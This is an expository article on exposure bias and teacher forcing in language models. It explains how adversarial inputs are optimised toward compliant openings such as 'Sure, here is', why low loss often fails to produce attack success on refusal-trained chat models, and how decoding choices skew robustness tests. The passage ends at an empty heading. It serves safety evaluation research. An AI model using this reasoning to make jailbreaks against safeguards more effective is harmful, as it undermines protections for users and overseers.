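# Exposure bias and the gap between low loss and attack success in language models

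## How language models are trained and how they write

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how developers train a language model and how it later writes. During training, the model predicts each word of a text written by someone else, always working from the real words that come before it, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. When the model writes, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. Researchers working on translation, image captions and speech recognition described the problem in 2015 and worried that a mistake early in a sentence would spoil the rest of it. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have also used the idea to explain why some adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model misbehave) look effective by one standard measure but then fail.

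### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four tokens. The network first computes a score for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, here 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary is far larger, but the calculation is the same.

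So far this covers only the next token. The probability of a longer text comes from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies one factor per token:

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

The vertical bar means "given", and a longer text has more factors. If the model is responding to a prompt, every factor also depends on the prompt. The history at a position consists of the response tokens before it. The rule is exact, so a model that predicts only the next token still assigns a probability to every possible text.

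Suppose a prompt asks about the weather, and the reference text, the response on which developers want to train or score the model, is "It is raining". Suppose too that each word is one token, and that the model assigns these probabilities:

| History | Next reference token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | It | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| It | is | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| It is | raining | 0.1 | 2.30 |

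The whole reference has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, and its teacher-forced loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.04, or 3.22. The last column adds up to the same figure because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token's contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

Some papers report this sum. Others divide it by the number of tokens, as Jurafsky and Martin do, which gives 1.07 here. The difference matters when comparing texts, because the sum can only rise as a text gets longer, while the average can rise or fall. Perplexity is e, the base of natural logarithms, raised to the power of this average, which gives 2.92. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models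 that cut text into tokens differently, because the formula depends on the number of tokens. Neither the average nor the perplexity shows how much each token adds to the loss. In the example, about seven tenths of the loss comes from the single token "raining".

### Teacher forcing

In every row of the table, the history comes from the reference, a practice called teacher forcing. The model might well have given "sunny" the highest probability as the third token, but if the reference continued, the model would still predict the fourth token from "It is raining".

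The name "teacher forcing" goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. In a passage quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, Williams and Zipser describe replacing a unit's actual output with a "teacher signal" in later computation, and they treat the technique as already in frequent use. A common comparison is with an exam in which each part builds on the previous answer. The examiner marks each part and then gives the student the right answer before the next one, so a mistake loses marks only on that part.

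The method has lasted partly because it is fast. The whole reference is available in advance, so the history at position 50 does not depend on the model's output at position 49. Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, can therefore process all positions of a text in parallel during training, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position (Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty, *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation*, 2023). Training on the model's own text loses much of this speed, because the model must first generate the text token by token. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) added a generation step to the training of a recurrent network, along with a second network to compare the two modes, and training took about three times as long.

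Lin and colleagues also credit teacher forcing with faster convergence and more stable training. Without it, a model at the start of training would have to learn from its own nearly random tokens, which teach it little. The reference text also becomes a less useful target, because once a model has written "It is sunny", a reference that reads "It is raining" no longer determines what should come next. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained an image-captioning model that was always fed its own previous tokens, while keeping the human caption as the target. It scored 11.2 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, against 28.8 for ordinary teacher forcing. On a second task, writing out the grammatical structure of sentences, a model trained the same way often produced invalid structures.

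Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, gives a different kind of reason for teacher forcing, arguing that it follows from the training objective and was not chosen as a shortcut. If the aim is to make the training texts as probable as possible, the chain rule requires the probability of each token given the real tokens before it. If the model's own tokens replace those real tokens, the product of these probabilities is no longer the probability of the text. Schmidt adds that a model with enough capacity could match the distribution of its training texts under this procedure. The text it generated, and so the histories it conditioned on, would then look like the training data. The mismatch therefore comes from the imperfections of real models, and it should shrink as models improve.

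Developers train modern chat models with the teacher-forced loss in pretraining, on enormous amounts of text, and again in instruction tuning, where the reference texts are good responses to instructions. In preference alignment, the last stage that Jurafsky and Martin describe, they train the model to produce responses that people prefer over responses that people reject. Some of the algorithms for this stage are on-policy, which means they have the model generate text and then train it on the result. A finished chat model may therefore have been trained on a fair number of histories that it generated itself, unlike most of the models that researchers had in mind in 2015.

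### Free-running generation

When a trained model generates text, it has no reference text to follow. It computes probabilities for the next token, a rule called the decoding method picks one token, and that token is added to the history. This process, called free-running generation, repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the text. The decoding method determines which histories the model has to continue.

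Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is deterministic, so the same model with the same prompt gives the same text every time. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the text tends to be generic and repetitive, so practitioners mostly avoid greedy decoding with large models.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text. If, after the weather prompt, "It" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "Rain" has 0.4, greedy decoding picks "It". If the most likely next words are then "is" at 0.8 and "sunny" at 0.3, it produces "It is sunny", which has probability 0.12. "Rain is falling" would have probability 0.32 if "is" and "falling" each had probability 0.9. Beam search reduces such errors by keeping several candidate texts at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both "It" and "Rain", extends each, keeps the best two results, and finds "Rain is falling" at the third step.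 The computation required grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Beam search works well in translation, where the source sentence leaves little freedom. Bengio and colleagues thought it could reduce the mismatch between training and use, but only somewhat, because the number of candidates stays small.

Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" 44 times in 100. This is the usual choice for large language models, but in its plain form it produces odd tokens fairly often, because there are so many of them, even though each has a tiny probability. A common adjustment is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is nearly greedy decoding.

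The size of the mismatch therefore depends on both the model and the decoding method. Plain sampling occasionally puts a strange token into the history. Greedy decoding produces histories more predictable than most human writing, and would do so even if the model matched its training data perfectly.

### Exposure bias

In June 2015 Bengio and colleagues described a "discrepancy" between training and use. When a model writes, an early mistake becomes part of its input and may put it in a state it never reached in training, where its mistakes compound. They noted that researchers in control and reinforcement learning had found the same problem in systems that make long series of decisions. They proposed scheduled sampling, a training method that gradually mixes the model's own tokens into the preceding text.

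Five months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) introduced the term exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* for the discrepancy that arises because a model is trained only on real text, never on its own output. They called generation under these conditions very brittle and expected errors to accumulate quickly. They had in mind short texts, typically 10 to 30 words.

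Both papers combine two claims that can be true or false separately: the histories differ between training and use, and this difference does harm that grows with the length of the text. Schmidt notes that people use "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably, although teacher forcing is at most the cause of exposure bias.

An imperfect model's generated histories almost certainly differ from real ones. Lamb and colleagues recorded the internal states of a recurrent network for speech synthesis, once with real histories and once in free-running generation, and plotted the states in two dimensions. After 500 steps the two sets of points occupied clearly separate regions, so the network was running in a condition that had not occurred in training. A plot of internal states cannot show whether this made the output worse.

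An unfamiliar history can still be a good one. Lin and colleagues mention in passing that tokens can be unexpected "though not necessarily wrong". For example, "It is sunny" is a fine start to a sentence even if the reference mentioned rain. How much the history matters also depends on the task. Schmidt thinks the model's own earlier words matter less in translation, where the source sentence remains available at every step, than in writing with no source. Responding to a detailed prompt presumably falls somewhere in between.

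Any imperfect model makes more errors in a longer text, with or without exposure bias, so a higher error count is not enough to show that errors accumulate. If one token in 100 goes wrong regardless of what came before, a response of 100 tokens contains one error on average and a response of 1,000 tokens contains ten, which is linear growth. Error accumulation means faster growth, because early errors make later ones more likely, and the 1,000 tokens might then contain 20 or 50 errors. Testing for it requires checking whether errors become more frequent towards the end of a text and whether the model's own earlier mistakes cause the increase.

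Bengio et al. and Ranzato et al. based their argument that errors accumulate on how models are trained and how they generate text. They also reported better scores for models trained partly on their own tokens, but a single score for a whole caption or translation does not show how its errors are spread. In 2019 Schmidt complained that nobody had yet separated exposure bias from how well a model predicts unseen text, and that researchers treated small gains in that prediction as their only evidence of having reduced exposure bias.

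### The puzzle in safety testing

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks for help embezzling money. The preferred response states that embezzlement is a felony and declines, while the rejected one begins with advice about fake expense reports. Researchers who test such training often pick a target opening, the fixed first words of a compliant response, such as "Sure, here is". They optimise an input to lower the teacher-forced loss of that opening, then let the model respond freely. A judge, which may be a person, a list of words or another model, decides whether the response counts as compliance. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the model complied. A lower loss does not reliably bring a higher success rate, though one would expect it to, and some researchers who have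 observed this blame exposure bias. They argue that the loss measures how probable each token of the opening is given the opening's earlier tokens, whereas in the test the model has to write those earlier tokens itself.

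## What a low loss guarantees about the generated text

When researchers optimise an input, they lower the loss of the whole opening, including the loss on the earlier tokens, which the model has to write itself in a test. The guarantee from a low total loss depends on how the model then picks its tokens.

### Sampling

Write L for the summed teacher-forced loss of a target, the fixed text that an input is meant to make the model write. L is minus the natural logarithm of the target's probability, so

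probability that sampling writes the target = exp(−L)

where exp(−L) means e raised to the power −L. "It is raining" had a summed loss of 3.22, and exp(−3.22) is 0.04, so one sample in 25 should read "It is raining".

The formula is exact even though teacher forcing supplied the histories, because as long as the model's output matches the target so far, its own history is identical to the reference history. Sampling draws "It" half of the time. The model then has the same history that the loss calculation used, so "is" follows with the same probability of 0.8. Samples that begin with another word have already missed the target, so their later words don't affect how often the model generates it.

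Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, rely on this to measure how much of a given book a model has memorised. They run the model once over a passage with teacher forcing and multiply the probabilities of its last 50 tokens, without generating anything. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, checked this calculation against real sampling. They had a model generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the predictions from the single pass.

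The probability that one sample succeeds also determines how many attempts are needed. If that probability is p, then n samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Generating "It is raining" takes 25 attempts on average, and 57 attempts give a 90% chance of generating it at least once.

A long target can be very unlikely even when the average loss per token is low. Cooper and colleagues give the example of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, which is an average loss of only 0.11. Sampling produces the whole text about 0.5% of the time, or 0.0027% of the time for 100 such tokens.

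The formula also requires the loss and the sampling to use the same probabilities. Lowering the temperature changes the sampling probabilities, and so does top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities. If any target token falls outside the top k, the model can't generate the target, even though the ordinary loss still implies a small chance that it will. Cooper and colleagues therefore apply the sampling rule to the probabilities before multiplying them.

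### Greedy decoding

If the summed loss L is below ln 2, about 0.69, greedy decoding is guaranteed to write the target. A loss this low means that the product of the target tokens' probabilities is above one half. No probability exceeds 1, so each target token's probability is at least as large as the product, and therefore also above one half. No other token can be as likely, so greedy decoding picks the first target token. The history then matches the reference, and the same argument applies to each later token in turn.

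The threshold is one half because a single other token might have all the remaining probability. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses this worst case in a model where random noise disturbs the scores. A target token with a probability of exactly one half then ranks first only half of the time, so a loss just under the bound leaves little safety margin if the test setup differs slightly from the one that produced the loss. A lemma in *MaxMatch* (2022), a paper on training classifiers with partly labelled data, states the bound for a single prediction: whenever the top choice is wrong, the loss on the right answer is at least ln 2.

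The bound applies to the loss summed over the target's tokens, so a ten-token target needs an average loss below 0.069 per token to meet it. Longer targets need a lower average.

Above the bound, greedy decoding may or may not produce the target. A token can be the top choice with less than half the probability, as "all" was with 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a text in which the top choice has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Greedy decoding produces this text every time. Sampling produces ten tokens of it in about three of 10,000 attempts, which corresponds to a summed loss of 8.

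### When the lower loss gives the worse result

Between these cases, whether greedy decoding produces the target depends on where in the target the loss falls. Suppose researchers have two candidate inputs for the same ten-token target. With input A, every token has a loss of 0.3. With input B, the first token has a loss of 2.0 and the other nine have essentially none.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
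| Average loss | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Summed loss | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.74 | 0.135 |
| Probability of each later token | 0.74 | 1 |
| Chance that sampling writes the target | 5% | 13.5% |
| Greedy decoding | writes the target | probably opens differently |

With input A, greedy decoding produces the target if the model runs with the same prompt format and settings used to compute the loss. With input B, it would do so only if no other first token had a probability above 0.135. At least seven other tokens would then have to share the remaining 0.865, which is unlikely if the model has a standard way of refusing. An optimiser that keeps the input with the lower loss keeps B, which is the better choice for sampling but probably not for greedy decoding.

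The average and the sum of the token losses can both hide one bad token among nine good ones. For a target of fixed length, the sum is the average times a constant, so the two rank all inputs the same way, and both are lower for B. Averages can mislead when targets differ in length. Under sampling, a five-token target with an average loss of 0.4 has a 13.5% chance of appearing, while a 20-token target with an average loss of 0.2 has a 1.8% chance. For greedy decoding, the largest loss of any single token is more useful than the average or the sum. It is 0.3 for A and 2.0 for B.

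Hayes and colleagues found a real case of this. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first half of a passage from its training data and checked whether it would produce the remaining 50 tokens. The first 36 were each the model's top choice. The 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding wrote a different token and never returned to the passage. If it had written the correct token, all the later ones would have been top choices too. With top-k sampling, the model writes the whole passage 16.2% of the time, which works out to an average loss of about 0.04 per token. Most people would call that loss very low, but one second-choice token was enough to make greedy decoding fail.

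The difference can also reverse a comparison between models. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, Hayes and colleagues found that greedy decoding reproduced more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data. With repeated sampling, GPT-Neo reproduced more at every number of attempts. The same arithmetic applies to these memorised texts and to the openings that attackers aim for, though the loss may be spread differently in those openings.

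*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robustness tests use greedy decoding. The optimiser then lowers a loss that predicts what the model will produce under sampling, while the test measures what it produces under greedy decoding. This mismatch alone could explain some of the cases in which an attack reaches a low loss but fails, even if the model has no weakness in handling its own text.

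### From the opening to a successful attack

So far the target has been the whole of what the model should write. In an attack it is only the opening, and the judge looks at the full response. Under sampling, the probability of success for one input is

P(success) = P(opening) × P(success after the opening) + (1 − P(opening)) × P(success after any other opening)

The loss determines P(opening), which is exp(−L), and carries no information about the other two probabilities.

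To see how much they can matter, suppose that with input A the model complies in 90% of the responses that begin with the target opening and in 10% of the others. A's overall success rate is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. If the corresponding figures for input B are 60% and 2%, its overall success rate is just under 10%. B then succeeds less often than A, despite its lower loss and more probable opening.

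If two inputs had the same chance of success after the opening, and the same lower chance after any other, the input with the lower loss would succeed more often. So when sampling gives a lower-loss input a truly lower success rate, the two inputs must differ in at least one of those chances. That is quite possible, because the optimised input stays in the prompt and affects every later token too.

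Even after the model writes the target opening, the attack can be far from certain to succeed. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model may write the full target and then "recover", continuing with a safe response. Driving the loss towards zero does not help prevent this. Under greedy decoding, the model already writes the opening every time once L is below ln 2, so lowering the loss further does not help with the opening either. If success changes as the loss falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the change must come from the continuation.

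A model can also comply without using the target opening. Beyer and colleagues note that nearly all published targets follow the same "Sure, here" template. They add that a model that naturally begins its compliant responses differently is harder to optimise against, so it looks more robust than it is. An input might make such a model much more likely to comply while barely changing the loss on "Sure, here is".

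Researchers could measure success directly by generating many responses and checking each for the behaviour in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that this comes closer to what researchers want to know than the probability of one specific output, but takes much more compute. That probability takes only a single pass through the model to compute, but may not reflect how often the model shows the behaviour. Beyer and colleagues want losses to be "consistent", meaning that a lower loss guarantees a higher success rate. They credit such losses with lasting progress in other areas of adversarial robustness, but doubt that fully consistent ones are feasible for models that generate text.

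### Whether "exposure bias" is the right name

Ranzato and colleagues used the term "exposure bias" for a fault in how a model learns. Optimising an adversarial input does not change the model's weights, so it does not change the model's ability to continue its own text. When applied to adversarial inputs, the term is an analogy in which the input takes the place of the weights and the target opening that of the training data.

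The analogy has some merit, because the optimiser tests the input only on histories taken from the target, never on what the model generates after a different first word. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes exposure bias as a shift in which the right continuation of a given history may stay the same, but the histories themselves differ greatly between training and use. A similar shift occurs with an optimised input whenever the model's output departs from the target.

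The two cases are less similar in what happens after the shift. In 2015, researchers worried that a model would write worse text once a mistake had put it in an unfamiliar context. A chat model that opens with "I'm sorry" is in a very familiar context, and its developers trained it to write the refusal that follows. The attacker counts this as a failure, but the text has not degraded. The response can also go wrong at a single token, as it does for input B, whereas *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) defines exposure bias through the accumulation of errors.

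The existing term "Loss-Evaluation Mismatch" fits the situation better. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016) uses it for a problem separate from exposure bias, in which developers train with a loss on single words and then evaluate whole texts by another measure. Ranzato and colleagues had drawn the same distinction without the name. This mismatch clearly occurs when researchers optimise an attack on the loss of a response's opening and then score it with a judge's verdict on the full response.

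Schmidt argues that exposure bias is a failure to generalise under some measure other than likelihood, usually an unstated one that varies with the task. Suppose a model generates two sentences that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, one good and one malformed. Test likelihood depends only on the probability that the model gives to the test sentences, so it penalises probability given to the good sentence as much as probability given to the malformed one. A reader who objects to the malformed sentence is applying a different standard. On this view, if remedies that mix the model's own words into training work, they work as regularisation, meaning adjustments that help a model do well beyond its training data.

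He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, support part of this with a short derivation. The average teacher-forced loss over real texts equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of text the model samples is from the distribution of real text. Training with real histories therefore already fits the model's free-running output to the data, and He and colleagues conclude that one should not simply call the objective biased. This divergence penalizes a model much more for neglecting real texts than for putting a little probability on nonsense, so the result is compatible with Schmidt's point about malformed sentences.

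Schmidt's experiments are consistent with his account but are weak evidence for it. When he trained small models on sentences from books, replacing about 1% of the words in the histories with the model's own predictions lowered the average loss on an unseen sentence from 53.01 to 52.90. Regularisation would have this effect, but a gain of 0.11 is tiny, and other causes could also produce it.

Adversarial inputs seem at first to fit Schmidt's definition well. The other measure is the judge's verdict, which is explicit this time. The optimiser has fitted the input to one text, and the question is whether the effect generalises to the many other responses that a judge would count as compliant. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) takes a similar view of ordinary training, arguing that the loss can predict later performance poorly and that the probability a model places on good responses of any kind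 is what matters.

The definition is too broad. It does not mention histories, so every input with a low loss and a failed attack counts as exposure bias, whether the model refused at the first word or halfway through. The term then describes the gap between loss and success without explaining it. He et al. also note that Schmidt gave no operational definition, so there is nothing to measure. Schmidt recommended studying exposure bias in text generated without a prompt. When a model responds to a given source text with greedy decoding, Schmidt argued, it has only one possible output, so there is no generation left in which it could generalise. Most attack tests also give the model a prompt and decode greedily.

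Exposure bias explains a failed attack only if the attack failed because the model was continuing from its own tokens, and would have succeeded had the model continued from the target's tokens. Input B could be such a case if the model complies once it is past the first word. A model that writes the whole target opening and then refuses is not such a case, because its history matched the reference at every token the loss covered.

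## Theory of how errors build up over a sequence

The claim that exposure bias makes errors accumulate has four premises:

1. An imperfect model sometimes picks a wrong token even when its history is real text.
2. In free-running generation, the wrong token stays in the history.
3. A model with a wrong token in its history goes on to make errors more often.
4. The model does not soon get back to good text.

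The first two hold for any real model. The dispute is about the third and fourth, and the best-known argument for error growth omits the third.

### An error rate of 1% per token

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token response has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no errors, and a 1,000-token response has about a 0.004% chance. Some researchers consider error growth a fundamental limitation of models that generate one token at a time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as an example.

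The calculation assumes errors are independent, but they may well cluster in difficult texts. Suppose nine texts in ten contain no errors and the tenth has an error rate of 10% per token. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of 100-token texts are now entirely correct.

It also assumes that one wrong token ruins the whole text. But a model that gives a wrong figure may correct it in the next sentence. If the model corrects nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of tokens are errors that remain uncorrected, and again about 90% of 100-token texts contain none.

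Assuming independence also removes exposure bias from the argument. If token 80 has a 1% chance of being wrong whatever the first 79 tokens were, the model does no worse on its own text than on real text. A model scored with teacher forcing would also get all 100 tokens right only 37% of the time. The argument shows that long texts without errors are rare at a fixed error rate, whether the preceding tokens come from the model or from real text.

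### Learning by imitation

A theory that does include the third premise comes from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn to make a series of decisions by imitating an expert. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained one program to steer a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a human player, and another to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program.

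The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the situations the expert meets and the action the expert takes in each. It then trains a program to predict the action from the situation. When the program drives, a small steering error takes the car closer to the edge of the road than the expert ever went. The recordings contain no example of how to steer back from there, so the next error may be larger.

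Language generation fits the same scheme:

| Imitation learning | Driving | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The view of the road | The prompt and the history |
| Action | A turn of the wheel | The next token |
| Expert | The human driver | The source of the training texts |
| Result of the action | The car moves | The token joins the history |

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* uses this scheme to show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with one particular loss. The expert here is an imaginary writer whose texts follow exactly the same distribution as the training data. At each step, the model's cost is its loss in excess of the expert's own:

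cost = average of log o(token | history) − log p(token | history)

Here, o is the expert's probability, p is the model's, and the average is over the tokens that the expert might write next. Suppose the expert continues "It is" with "sunny" half of the time and "raining" the other half. A perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 at this step but a cost of zero. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92, so its cost is about 0.22. The subtracted term does not depend on the model, so minimising the cost over real histories produces the same model as minimising the teacher-forced loss.

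The theory then adds up the cost along histories that the expert wrote, as in training, and compares this total with the regret, which is the same cost added up along histories that the model wrote. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) calls the difference between the two sets of histories "covariate shift", a statistical term. It contrasts behaviour cloning with interactive methods, in which the learner acts during training and so practises on situations it will later meet.

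### Where quadratic growth comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the regret of behaviour cloning has an upper bound that grows with the square of the number of steps, T. To see why, suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let e be the learner's average chance, over the T steps, of choosing a different action from the expert in situations the expert reached.

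Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do, so it has no extra cost. The chance that it has made a mistake by any step is at most the sum of the chances at all T steps, which is Te. After a mistake, each further step can add at most 1 to the cost. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most Te, and the total over T steps is at most T²e.

If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the total would be only Te. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* carries both figures over to language models:

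Te ≤ regret ≤ T²e

The worst case takes the third and fourth premises to the extreme, with one wrong token making every later token wrong. For an error rate of 0.1% per token on real histories, the expected number of wrong tokens would be:

| Length in tokens | Mistakes have no later effect (Te) | One mistake spoils all later tokens | Upper bound (T²e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
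| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 200 tokens doubles the errors in the second column and nearly quadruples them in the third. Growth in the third column slows at greater lengths because the number of wrong tokens can't exceed the length of the text.

Errors can grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each output in a sequence from the correct previous output, then has to run on its own outputs. Kääriäinen's formula for the number of mistakes fits a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which each should copy the one before. After a mistake, every output is wrong until a second mistake reverses the first. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs, close to the worst case.

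Ordinary text is much less rigid than such a chain, and an upper bound shows only how fast errors could grow, not that they will. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* overstates the case when it argues from such a bound that a model on unfamiliar histories "inevitably" degenerates into hallucination. Only measurement can show how fast errors grow in a given model. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* reports that errors in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, grow faster than linearly but total far less than T²e.

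The bound's conditions also fit language poorly. The bound requires a cost per step of at most 1, but the excess log loss has no maximum. It also requires e to be at least as large as the chance that the model and the expert choose differently. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* assumes that this holds for the log loss. Suppose the expert chooses between two words at 50/50 and the model at 51/49. The two will differ at least 1% of the time, even if their random choices are matched as closely as possible. The excess loss is only 0.0002, which makes e fifty times too small for the proof to work.

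The lower figure, Te, is not a strict minimum either, because a model may do better on its own text than on real text. This could happen if most of its errors involve rare names and it seldom writes any. Te is better read as the baseline for a model whose earlier output doesn't affect its error rate.

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that grows only linearly in T. Let e be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, then the learner's total extra cost is at most uTe. When the expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. When mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

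An odd adjective in a piece of writing does almost no harm, while a wrong number at the start of a calculation can spoil the whole answer, so u must vary widely between tasks. Even where a skilled writer could recover from an error, the model keeps errors from building up only if it also has a low error rate on its own histories. A low teacher-forced loss is no direct evidence that it does. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues proposed, addresses this by asking the expert what to do in situations that the learner has reached.

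### What a low loss guarantees for the whole text

Defenders of teacher forcing can reply with the link that He and colleagues drew between the teacher-forced loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from real texts to the model's own. For texts of T tokens, with e as the average excess loss per token, the divergence is

KL(real texts ‖ model's texts) = Te

By the chain rule, the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's and the model's probabilities for a text is a sum with one term per token. Averaged over real texts, these terms are the per-token excess losses defined above. A small total excess loss therefore limits how far the model's own texts can differ from real ones, even though training never included a history that the model had written.

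Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a statement about probabilities. For any outcome that a text can have, such as containing a false date,

|P(outcome in real texts) − P(outcome in model's texts)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

With a total excess loss of 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.1. So if 5% of real texts contain a false date, at most 15% of the model's texts do. The bound covers every kind of error, including those caused by earlier errors, so nothing needs to be added for accumulation.

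If the excess per token stays fixed, the guarantee disappears quickly as the text gets longer. An excess of 0.1 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity only about 10% above the best possible, but over 100 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, and the right-hand side of Pinsker's inequality is then √5, or about 2.24. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the inequality gives no information once its right-hand side reaches 1. This happens at a total of 2 nats, which is 0.02 per token for 100 tokens and 0.002 for 1,000. A sharper bound by Bretagnolle and Huber never goes above 1, but at 10 nats it still allows a difference of 0.99998. The model's text may still be good at that point, but the loss no longer guarantees it.

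An adversarial input is a special case in which the only "real text" is the target opening, which the imaginary expert writes every time. The expert's own loss is zero, so the whole summed loss L is excess, and the divergence equals L. For L = 0.02, Pinsker's inequality allows a different opening in up to 10% of samples, while the exact figure, 1 − exp(−L), is 2%. An optimiser can realistically get the summed loss this low because openings are short. Errors also have little room to accumulate, since over ten tokens the quadratic bound is only ten times the linear figure, but the guarantee covers only the opening and not the text after it.

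### Whether longer texts must be worse

The 0.1-nat example assumed that the excess per token stays the same as texts get longer. It need not. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that training on the log loss can avoid error growth entirely under certain conditions. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues give,

D² ≤ 2 ln(N / δ) / n

Here n is the number of training texts, N is the number of models that training can choose among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. If a judge scores each text between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below that of real texts. The formula does not include the length of the texts. With a million possible models, 10,000 training texts and a 5% chance of failure, D is at most 0.058.

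The theorem requires that the training texts be independent samples, that training find the model that makes them most probable, and that one of the available models match the distribution of real texts exactly. N must also not grow with length. Transformers meet a version of this condition because they use the same weights at every position. With a separate network for each position, ln N would grow in proportion to the length, which would weaken the guarantee. Real networks have infinitely many possible settings, but Rohatgi and colleagues note that a standard argument extends the result to them.

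This does not contradict the quadratic bound, because the two results measure harm differently. Ross and Bagnell add up the harm at every step, so the total can grow with the length of the task. If the whole text gets a single verdict, the harm is at most 1, so the expected harm is at most the chance of ever making a mistake, which is at most Te. This removes one factor of T. The other factor comes from holding e, the error per token, fixed. In practice e can fall as T rises, because a longer training text gives the model more examples to learn from. The choice of loss also matters. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, Foster and colleagues showed that log loss scales better with length than squared loss or a simple count of mistakes, even in the ideal case where one model fits exactly.

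That ideal case is the condition least likely to hold. A model of limited size can't represent the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small model can't fully match a much stronger one it is imitating. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that errors can then grow with length again. They constructed cases in which the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the real texts, but training on the log loss produces a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the length, until it reaches a ceiling.

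Training on log loss can select a worse model over a better one. Suppose one candidate is exactly right about 9,999 texts in 10,000 but gives the remaining one zero probability. Its average log loss is infinite, so training will select any candidate with a finite loss over it, even one whose typical text is poor. The construction by Rohatgi and colleagues shows that error can grow with sequence length even when no candidate has such extreme probabilities.

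Rohatgi and colleagues also call this growth "exposure bias", but they attribute it to a model that can't fit the data and a loss that adds up over single tokens. They proved that every training objective of this additive form has worst cases in which the error grows at least in proportion to length, even when the model trains on its own histories, as in interactive methods. A statistical method avoids the growth, but it requires too much computation to be practical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also showed that no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simplified class of language models. These results don't establish how close a current large model comes to the worst case.

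### Weighting errors by position

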